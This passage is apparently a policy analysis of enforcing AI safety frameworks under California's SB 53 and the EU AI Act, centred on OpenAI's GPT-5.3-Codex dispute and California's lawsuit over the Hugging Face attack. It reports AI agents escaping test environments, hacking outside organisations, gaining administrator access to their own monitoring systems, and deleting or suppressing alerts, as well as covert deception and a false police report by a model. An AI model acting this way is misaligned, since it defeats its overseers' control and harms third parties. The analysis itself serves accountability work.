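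An outsider first has to work out which document is legally binding. Anthropic, for example, has both its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher calls the Frontier Compliance Framework significantly thinner because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, it probably wouldn't violate SB 53's duty to follow the framework, but a false public statement about having kept the promise might still violate the law's ban on misleading statements.

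The next step is to keep dated copies, since a company can replace the text on its website at any time. Software can do this cheaply. Open Terms Archive has saved 56 terms and policies from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. The same method would date a new framework's publication to within about half a day. It wouldn't show when staff began to work under the new text, so a company that published two months late could appear to have published on time.

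Comparing the old and new versions of a framework can reveal changes that the company didn't mention. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it included a log of twelve key changes. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out a change that the log omits. In the old version, OpenAI promised to test models that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. Such fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary testing misses. The new version mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI releases a model's weights. SB 53 didn't exist at the time, but today a justification that left out a change this large could be misleading.

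Comparing versions of a framework can also show that a developer has removed a threshold. SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), found that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. The timing is suspicious, but the two versions don't show why xAI removed the thresholds.

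### Comparing promises with model reports

Outsiders can check a promise most easily when it contains a number and the company publishes the result. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so xAI had at most broken a voluntary promise. If the same release had happened in 2026, the Attorney General would have had an unusually simple case.

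Most promises are harder to check. Google committed in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on a new model from the start.

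The inference is plausible, but only Google knows which model it was running. If Google did the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise even though it published nothing about them. Under SB 53, it might be more useful to ask whether the update was a new or substantially modified model, because Google would then have had to publish a transparency report by 12 February.

### What framework scores measure

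Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent, and firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them through safeguards, and governance, which covers who makes and checks decisions.

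Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The study also includes a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve companies.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
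| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **Anthropic, 34%** | **54%** |

The exact ranking is open to some doubt. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores, but the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressing a criterion is a matter of judgment. The study ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

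Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's 34 percent was for a policy it replaced in February 2026, and a later revision of the study mentions the new policy but doesn't score it. The 34 percent also doesn't cover the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. The study scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive.

A low score is not evidence of a violation, because the study measures what a company has promised, not what it has done. A precise framework scores better than a vague one but is easier to break, because it contains more specific promises, as xAI's 50 percent limit shows. The criteria also go far beyond what SB 53 requires. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, but SB 53 doesn't require one.

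A score of zero can still be a useful lead if the criterion overlaps with one of the ten matters that California requires a framework to cover. Someone would then have to read the framework to check whether it omits that matter.

The scores may be more useful in the EU, where signatories of the Code of Practice promise a "state-of-the-art" framework. If a company lacks a commitment that its peers already make, the AI Office could cite this as evidence that the company's framework is no longer state-of-the-art. Stelling and colleagues do not claim this themselves. They say that by "leading practices" they mean only the highest-scoring provisions, not "best practices" in the Code's technical sense.

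### What the Midas Project accused OpenAI of

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. But the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out.

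The rating matters because it determines which safeguards OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires. For a model with High cyber capability, the framework requires tight security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or evading their monitoring.

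The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting the misalignment safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

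OpenAI had made the same argument in the system card, where it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could seem to require the safeguards for every High cyber model. It promised to state the condition more explicitly in future versions.

The alleged breach concerns how OpenAI used the model internally, and the public release mattered mainly because the system card came with it. OpenAI could have broken the promise weeks before the release, or not at all if it used the model internally only on a small scale. The system card doesn't give the scale of that use, but it mentions a monitoring system that covers all internal use of Codex through the standard tools, which suggests the use was substantial.

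### Which reading fits the framework better

The Midas Project first points to the table, where the entry on misalignment safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI describes the risk.

OpenAI's best reply is that the two columns should be read together. The risk column describes two dangers. The first is that attackers use the model to automate and scale up their attacks, which the misuse safeguards address. The second is that the model bypasses OpenAI's own controls, which the text links to long-range autonomy. On this reading, if the model can't act alone for long, the second danger doesn't arise and the misalignment safeguards have nothing to prevent. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI also tells its staff to identify how the risk could plausibly arise in a given deployment and choose safeguards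 accordingly.

A second table also seems to support OpenAI's reading, but it is consistent with the Midas Project's too. It lists long-range autonomy as a capability that OpenAI is still researching. The potential response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model also has High capabilities in any tracked category. This could mean that the safeguards always depend on both long-range autonomy and a High capability. On the Midas Project's reading, the entry would extend the safeguards to biology and AI self-improvement, where a High rating doesn't otherwise call for them.

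An appendix on misalignment safeguards is the most damaging passage for OpenAI. It lists several claims the company can establish to meet the standard, including that the model lacks autonomous capability, and suggests evaluations of long-range autonomy as evidence. A lack of autonomy therefore looks like something OpenAI has to demonstrate to satisfy the requirement, rather than a reason the requirement doesn't apply. OpenAI can answer that the appendix calls its examples illustrative.

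Several critics saw no ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. However, AI Lab Watch had noticed the ambiguity in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. It wrote in a post that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards, with a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. The post is very critical of OpenAI, so its author had no obvious reason to make excuses for the company.

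On balance, the Midas Project has the better reading, mainly because of the appendix, but OpenAI's is not absurd. A court might also compare the framework to a contract, where judges often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. OpenAI alone wrote the framework, though the comparison isn't exact because nobody signed it with OpenAI.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so an honest misreading would help OpenAI mainly against a charge of making a false statement about its compliance.

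### Whether the model lacked long-range autonomy

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it still matters whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Proxy evaluations measure something related to the ability. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy.

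Some results in the system card support OpenAI's position. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, it failed 3 of 15 scenarios, including one that required it to evade detection.

Other results in the same document support the opposite conclusion. The model completed the other 12 scenarios, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. During testing of the detection scenario, the model also found a key in a log file, used it to enter the simulated network's security monitoring system, and deleted the alerts it had set off.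 OpenAI then closed this loophole.

OpenAI's definitions of long-range autonomy and High cyber capability also overlap. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that realizes a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack. A model can reach the High cyber threshold by automating a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target, which is nearly the same ability, and OpenAI said that it could not rule out automation at this level. The definitions do differ, since a model can also reach High by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, and long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it. But if OpenAI is very unsure whether a model can automate a complete attack, it is hard for it to be fairly sure that the model lacks the autonomy to carry one out.

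OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy differently. It assumed the model might have High cyber capability because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it hadn't seen evidence of it. The framework doesn't specify what to assume when autonomy is uncertain.

On the Midas Project's reading, this uncertainty probably puts OpenAI in breach unless it met the misalignment standard in another way. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for about five months, but it reviewed the model's actions after they had happened. It conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks. The company could instead have tried to show that the model reliably behaved as intended. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low but nonzero rates of covert deception.

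If OpenAI's reading is correct, the published evidence does not show whether the company complied. To find out, an investigator would need the internal test results and the records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the committee of company leaders that advises on safeguards. The group's records should exist, because the framework commits OpenAI to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning.

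### What followed

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The European Commission couldn't use its formal powers until that August.

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, still described the misalignment safeguards as part of the framework and reported no official action on the February claim. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, argued that the models behind the hack clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had worked independently over a weekend, and asked where the safeguards were. His argument is strong for the July models, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

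Experts also asked whether the July models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the hack would qualify.

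The clarification that OpenAI promised in February raises the legal question of whether it would be a material modification, which the company would have to publish and justify within 30 days. If OpenAI adds the autonomy condition to the list of safeguards, it will see the edit as explaining what the text always meant. Under the Midas Project's reading, the edit removes a safeguard from some models and is therefore a material modification. Publishing a justification in either case would take OpenAI very little effort.

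OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by adding the condition before it used the model. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

### How outsiders can report a violation

SB 53 has no formal complaint procedure for framework violations. Anyone can write to the Attorney General, but he doesn't have to reply or investigate. His office doesn't comment on investigations, so the sender may never learn whether the tip was useful. A good tip would include dated copies of the framework, the exact promise, and the passage in the model report that appears to contradict it. It could also list the internal records that would settle the matter, which would make a subpoena easier to write. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, those records would include the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning on autonomy.

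The EU's AI Office has an online complaints tool for the public, but according to Help Net Security it doesn't accept complaints about model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, so a researcher who discovers that a company has ignored its safety framework can't use the tool to report it.

Article 89 of the AI Act gives "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI products on somebody else's model, a formal right to complain to the AI Office. The complainant emails a signed form, so it can't remain anonymous. It has to explain why it qualifies, identify the provisions it thinks the model provider has infringed, and give its reasons and any evidence. Many of these companies will hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on, and most have little reason to study its safety framework.

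A downstream company could, however, attach a watchdog's analysis to its own complaint. A watchdog might also try to qualify as a downstream provider by building a small product on the model and offering it in the EU. The Act sets no minimum size for such providers, but the AI Office might doubt that a product built for this purpose counts.

Article 90 lets the AI Office's scientific panel send the office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its work.

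An alert concerns the danger a model poses, so a late or badly written framework isn't enough to justify one. A missing safeguard could be enough if the panel suspects that the model is dangerous without it. Outsiders have no right to demand an alert, but they can send evidence to the panel's members.

Outside groups can also write to the AI Office, though a letter, unlike a downstream complaint, has no formal status. A Commission official told Soares that the Commission would monitor concerns raised by national regulators and EU citizens. The office's AI safety team had 38 staff in July 2026, so a well-documented comparison from an outside group could save it a lot of work.

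### What outsiders can't see

Outside groups can see least about how developers use models internally. They could argue about OpenAI's misalignment safeguards only because OpenAI described its internal monitoring in the system card and admitted the monitoring's weaknesses. If OpenAI had kept the model in-house, it would not have had to publish a transparency report, and the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the framework. The published account is still only a summary of an internal safeguards report that contains more detail.

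A candid company can therefore attract more accusations than a secretive one. A company that wrote only "we applied all appropriate safeguards" would have given its critics much less detail to challenge, although it would risk a penalty for a misleading statement if the claim was false.

Archiving every version of a framework doesn't help with a figure that the company has redacted in all of them.

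In the EU, outsiders often have no framework text to archive or compare, because the Code requires companies to publish at most a summary. The framework that the same company publishes for California may contain different promises. If a company had promised the AI Office misalignment safeguards for every High cyber model, with no condition about autonomy, nobody outside the Office and the company would know about the promise or be able to tell whether the company had broken it.

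## What California has done so far

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the safety of its model testing. The suit brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and for public nuisance. It does not seek SB 53's penalty, although OpenAI is one of the few companies known to be covered by that law.

### From February to the subpoena

In February 2026, news reports described an AI accountability programme in Attorney General Rob Bonta's office. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, and the Midas Project had just made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

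In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company, relying on consumer-protection and privacy law. The letter's legal basis is weak evidence about the strength of SB 53, because a joint letter has to rest on the kinds of law that its signatories share. Other states can't enforce a Californian statute, and most had no similar law of their own. But California again relied on older law when it sued alone in November, and the need for shared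 law can't explain that choice.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to his office's account in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October, but the office announced it around 30 September. The complaint mentions "subpoenas" in the plural, so there may have been another one later.

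The suit came about seven weeks after that announcement. Bonta announced it in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Seven weeks is a short time to investigate hundreds of agents and an unknown number of incidents, but the state didn't have to start from scratch, because OpenAI had already published a technical report on the attack and commissioned an independent one.

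### What the state alleges

In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models carelessly, misleading the public about the precautions it took, and obstructing the investigation. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has yet to prove them.

The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes" them from experimental ones. It also claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

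To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers need a version that doesn't refuse to try. Safety frameworks rely on the results of such tests, so removing safeguards isn't careless in itself. The state has a stronger argument about the test environment. When a model's safeguards are removed, OpenAI depends much more on the environment to contain the model and on monitoring to reveal an escape, and both failed in July.

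The deception claim rests on OpenAI's public assurances. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This admission is useful evidence for the state because it comes from the company itself. But the exact wording of the assurances will matter, because large gaps in monitoring would contradict a promise of constant oversight but not a general statement that OpenAI monitors its models.

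Bonta's complaint also cites two of OpenAI's later publications, according to Broadband Breakfast. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These publications are better evidence of a continuing danger than of OpenAI lying before July, because the company may not have known these things when it gave its assurances.

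According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If this is accurate, the state sued without the internal test results, monitoring logs and staff messages that would show most clearly what OpenAI knew. KPBS reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. SB 53's $1 million penalty doesn't cover the law's whistleblower rules, so if OpenAI had a policy of doing this, the UCL would be a natural way to penalize it.

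### What the figure of 80 incidents means

The complaint cites OpenAI's reported admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS, that is more than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. The public might not have learned of the figure without an investigation.

But the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents hacked 80 organisations. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed them as cyberattacks. The complaint's introduction doesn't define "lost control", which could cover an agent that opened a forbidden website as well as one that broke into a company's servers. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the cases sound more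 alike than the evidence shows.

Some of the other incidents were clearly serious. The complaint describes unauthorised access to, and attacks on, code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. This matters for the safety of future tests, because a company can't rely on its monitoring if the agents can take over the computers that run it.

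### What the state wants from the court

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure environments for testing models, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

The state also wants OpenAI to return money that people and organisations lost because of its practices, and to give up any profits it made from those practices. The profits would be hard to calculate because the state would have to show how careless testing indirectly earned or saved the company money, perhaps by helping it release a product sooner.

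KPBS reports that the state is seeking monetary damages. The complaint's title is more precise and lists "abatement, injunction, civil penalties, and other equitable relief". Abatement means ending a nuisance. Hugging Face would normally have to bring its own claim to seek damages for the attack.

Each defendant in California's lawsuit against OpenAI would face penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and allows for up to 100 more.

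The nuisance claim is harder to establish than the UCL claim. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the best-documented victim is a single company. The state therefore relies heavily on risk, arguing that almost anything connected to the internet could be in danger the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents. The state also argues, according to IBTimes UK, that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI can reply that testing has great social value because nobody can manage a model's dangers without measuring them. The state would presumably answer that OpenAI could have run the same tests in a more secure environment.

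### Whether the complaint uses SB 53

The complaint's title page cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute, but the state could still bring SB 53 into the case by arguing that violating it was an "unlawful" practice under the UCL.

The complaint's introduction doesn't mention SB 53. But it gives the state's account of events rather than its detailed legal argument, so the state may still use SB 53 in this way elsewhere in the complaint.

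Press accounts don't make this clear either. Smalley says the case is about "unfair and unlawful" practices, while the Los Angeles Times calls them "unfair" or "fraudulent". Even if the state does allege unlawful practices, the law it accuses the company of breaking may not be SB 53. California's computer-crime law, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, is an obvious alternative in a case about hacking.

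The introduction also doesn't clearly refer to OpenAI's safety framework. It comes closest with an allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but it doesn't name them. The state may mean the Preparedness Framework, although "internal" is an odd word for a document that OpenAI publishes on its website. It may instead mean unpublished security rules. Breaking such a rule would violate SB 53's duty to follow the framework only if the rule were part of the framework.

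The introduction relies much more openly on OpenAI's public statements. According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI's "misleading statements to consumers and the public" violated state law. SB 53's own ban on misleading statements might not cover a general assurance that test environments are secure, because OpenAI could say it meant ordinary computer security rather than catastrophic risk. Under the UCL, the state doesn't have to connect the assurance to a possible catastrophe.

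### OpenAI's reply

According to CBS News, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to have singled out the company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently since July to understand and address the problem, and that it had published its reports, notified affected organisations, strengthened the safeguards on its research systems, and created a process for identifying and disclosing further cases.

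KPBS notes that two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, have said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the testing organisation METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If so, OpenAI's monitoring may not have been unusually weak.

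Four non-profits brought a private UCL case only days before the state sued. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. Its examples include a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the Attorney General, the plaintiffs will have to show that they lost money or property. They also ask the court to treat the problem as industry-wide, which is closer to how OpenAI describes it.

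Showing that the problem is widespread probably won't work as a legal defence. A company that misled the public about its own monitoring can't excuse itself by pointing out that its rivals' monitoring was just as bad. Such evidence could even help the state's case, because if every major laboratory knew that agents escape from test environments, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the July attack.

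The comparison could help OpenAI more when the court considers what was reasonable. If OpenAI had followed the industry's best practice and its agents escaped anyway, it would seem much less fair for the state to call it reckless. OpenAI could also object that an order covering only its own tests would put it at a disadvantage while its competitors carried on as before. That is a reason for Bonta to investigate the competitors too, which the suit doesn't prevent.

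Pusateri and the state also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. He said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to, while the state says in its complaint that OpenAI "thwarted" the office's efforts. The public can't tell who is right without seeing the questions and the answers. OpenAI may have sent redacted documents to stall, or as a first instalment while its lawyers negotiated over confidentiality. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the material, because both sides in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and the judge can enforce those demands.

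### Why the state may have preferred older laws

Bonta's public remarks suggest he sees this as an ordinary dangerous-product case. At his press conference, he said the rule was the same for a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". The reasons that follow are inferences, not explanations he has given.

The need for court orders is probably the strongest reason for Bonta to use laws other than SB 53. He wants OpenAI to change its tests, but SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. The UCL allows an injunction, and nuisance law allows the court to order abatement. Even if SB 53 had covered every fact in the case, Bonta would still have needed another law to get the orders he wants.

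The scope of SB 53 is almost as good an explanation. The law doesn't directly require a secure test environment, so a developer whose framework promises little about testing can test carelessly without violating SB 53. At least one of the models behind the July attack was unreleased, according to Engadget, so SB 53 didn't require a transparency report for it. Public accounts describe no deaths or injuries, so OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to OES either.

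OpenAI's October disclosure fits SB 53 better, because a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. Whether OpenAI had to report these cases depends on details it may not have made public. Broadband Breakfast reports that the agents were able to suppress alerts, but not whether they did so by deception.

The wording of OpenAI's framework could also have discouraged the state from using SB 53. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the company and its critics read the same promise differently, and the text gave each side some support. Bonta might have a stronger case over the July models, which worked on their own for days, but he would still have to persuade a judge that the framework required a particular safeguard for them. No court seems to have interpreted SB 53 yet, and a loss in the first case could encourage other developers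 to write their frameworks as vaguely as OpenAI's. Under the UCL, the state can rely on well-developed case law instead.

The state's lack of documents makes a framework case even harder. Bonta would want to know which safeguards OpenAI had in place, how it rated the models and what its Safety Advisory Group advised. If OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts and redacted letters, he didn't have those records in November. He could begin the deception claim without them by comparing OpenAI's published assurances with its published admissions.

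SB 53's $1 million cap doesn't fully explain why Bonta chose the UCL, because he couldn't have been sure that the UCL would bring a larger penalty. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one UCL violation by each of the two named defendants, the maximum penalty at $2,500 per violation would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the court instead found that the company had misled 100,000 users and counted each of them, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant, but OpenAI would certainly fight that method of counting.

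SB 53's duties are cumulative with those under other laws, so he could have asked for its penalty alongside the UCL's injunction. The difficulty of proving a violation explains why he left the penalty out better than the cap and the lack of injunctions do, since those explain only why SB 53 wasn't enough by itself. A weak SB 53 claim would have given OpenAI something to attack early in the case and added relatively little to what the state could win.

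### Whether California has used SB 53's penalty

When Bonta sued, no SB 53 penalty was publicly known in connection with the Hugging Face attack or GPT-5.3-Codex. California could still have enforced the law privately. For example, a company that received a private letter about a missing justification could publish one in response. Bonta's office might consider that successful enforcement, but outsiders couldn't count it.

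The suit against OpenAI had also barely begun. No court had ruled on whether the company broke the law or created a nuisance, as IBTimes UK noted after the filing. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so even if OpenAI received this one on the day Bonta filed it, its formal answer wasn't due until mid-December.

Bonta could still add an SB 53 claim if the documents he obtains show that OpenAI broke its framework, but he may not have long. California generally gives the state one year to sue for a penalty when the statute sets no time limit, and SB 53's penalty clause sets none. The limit for UCL claims is four years. If the one-year limit applies and runs from the conduct, Bonta would have until February 2027 to seek a penalty over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and until July 2027 to seek one over the Hugging Face attack. A court might start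 the year later for facts that the state couldn't reasonably have discovered sooner. That would help Bonta with OpenAI's unpublished test records, but probably not with the system card, which was public on the day of the release.

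## What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office spent a year talking to model providers before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. By early December, the only one of these powers it was publicly known to have used was the power to request information from providers.

### A year of duties without enforcement

In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Until then, both were voluntary. Anthropic, for example, had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed politicians.

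The AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with providers in the year before August 2026. According to the European Commission, it received information from them and tried to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. Signatories of the Code of Practice also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the Office's approach in this period "very cooperative". He saw it first-hand, but from the companies' side, as a lawyer who represents model providers.

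It is hard to tell whether any of this changed a safety framework, because the Commission's account doesn't name a company or a revision. Companies revised their frameworks during the year, and Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but an outsider can't tell whether the AI Office asked for any of these changes or objected to them.

Suppose the Office told a company in March that its threshold for cyberattacks was too vague, and the company tightened it in May. The company would explain the change in a changelog sent to the Office. The public might notice the new threshold in the framework the company publishes for California, but would not learn that the Office had suggested it. If the company had ignored the advice, the public would have seen no sign of the exchange. The dialogues may therefore have worked better or worse than the public evidence suggests.

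According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies had neither taken part in the informal dialogues nor published the required summary of their training data. Without enforcement powers, the AI Office can do little about companies that don't take part.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office probably sent its first requests on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives, three weeks after the Commission gained its powers. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday, but that can't be right. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests by 26 August.

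The requests covered two subjects. The safety questions went to developers of the most advanced models and had three topics:

- **Security.** Virkkunen said this included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Mondaq describes the topic as protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks", which presumably includes burglars and dishonest employees who might steal a model's weights.
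- **External evaluation.** The Office asked how companies use outside experts to test their models.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how companies keep track of a model once it is on the market.

The AI Office's other questions were about how companies comply with EU copyright rules. It also demanded the missing summaries of training data, which let copyright holders check whether a developer may have used their work. These duties apply to general-purpose models whether or not they are dangerous, and are unrelated to safety frameworks.

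It isn't clear how many companies had to answer the safety questions, and the reported figure of more than 30 isn't a reliable count of them. Mondaq links that figure only to requests about copyright and training data. Borak reported that the requests to these companies, in the US, Europe and Asia, also concerned safety and security. Mätzler describes a request to providers in general, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. If he is right, Mondaq and Borak may each be describing part of the same set of requests.

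The requests also had a confusing title, "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Providers still had to answer, because the rule that lets a company ignore a simple request covers only AI systems.

### Whether the AI Office asked about safety frameworks

The public descriptions of the August requests don't mention any questions about publishing, revising or following a safety framework. But the Office hasn't published the questions, and the additional ones on Article 55 could well include some about frameworks.

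The AI Office also had less reason to ask for frameworks, because companies that have signed the Code already have to submit theirs.

The AI Office's questions on the three known safety topics could still help it find a broken promise. Suppose a company's framework requires outside experts to test every major model before release, and the company's answer lists the experts and the dates of their work. If the tests of one model began a week after its release, the company has contradicted its framework. The Office could discover this without asking about the framework, but only if someone there compares the answer with the framework.

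The question about outside experts has a weaker legal basis than Virkkunen suggested. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she told journalists in Lisbon the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't expressly require outsiders to carry it out. The detailed commitment to external evaluation is in the Code, which allows exceptions. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that thorough testing by its own staff is enough.

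### Who received the requests

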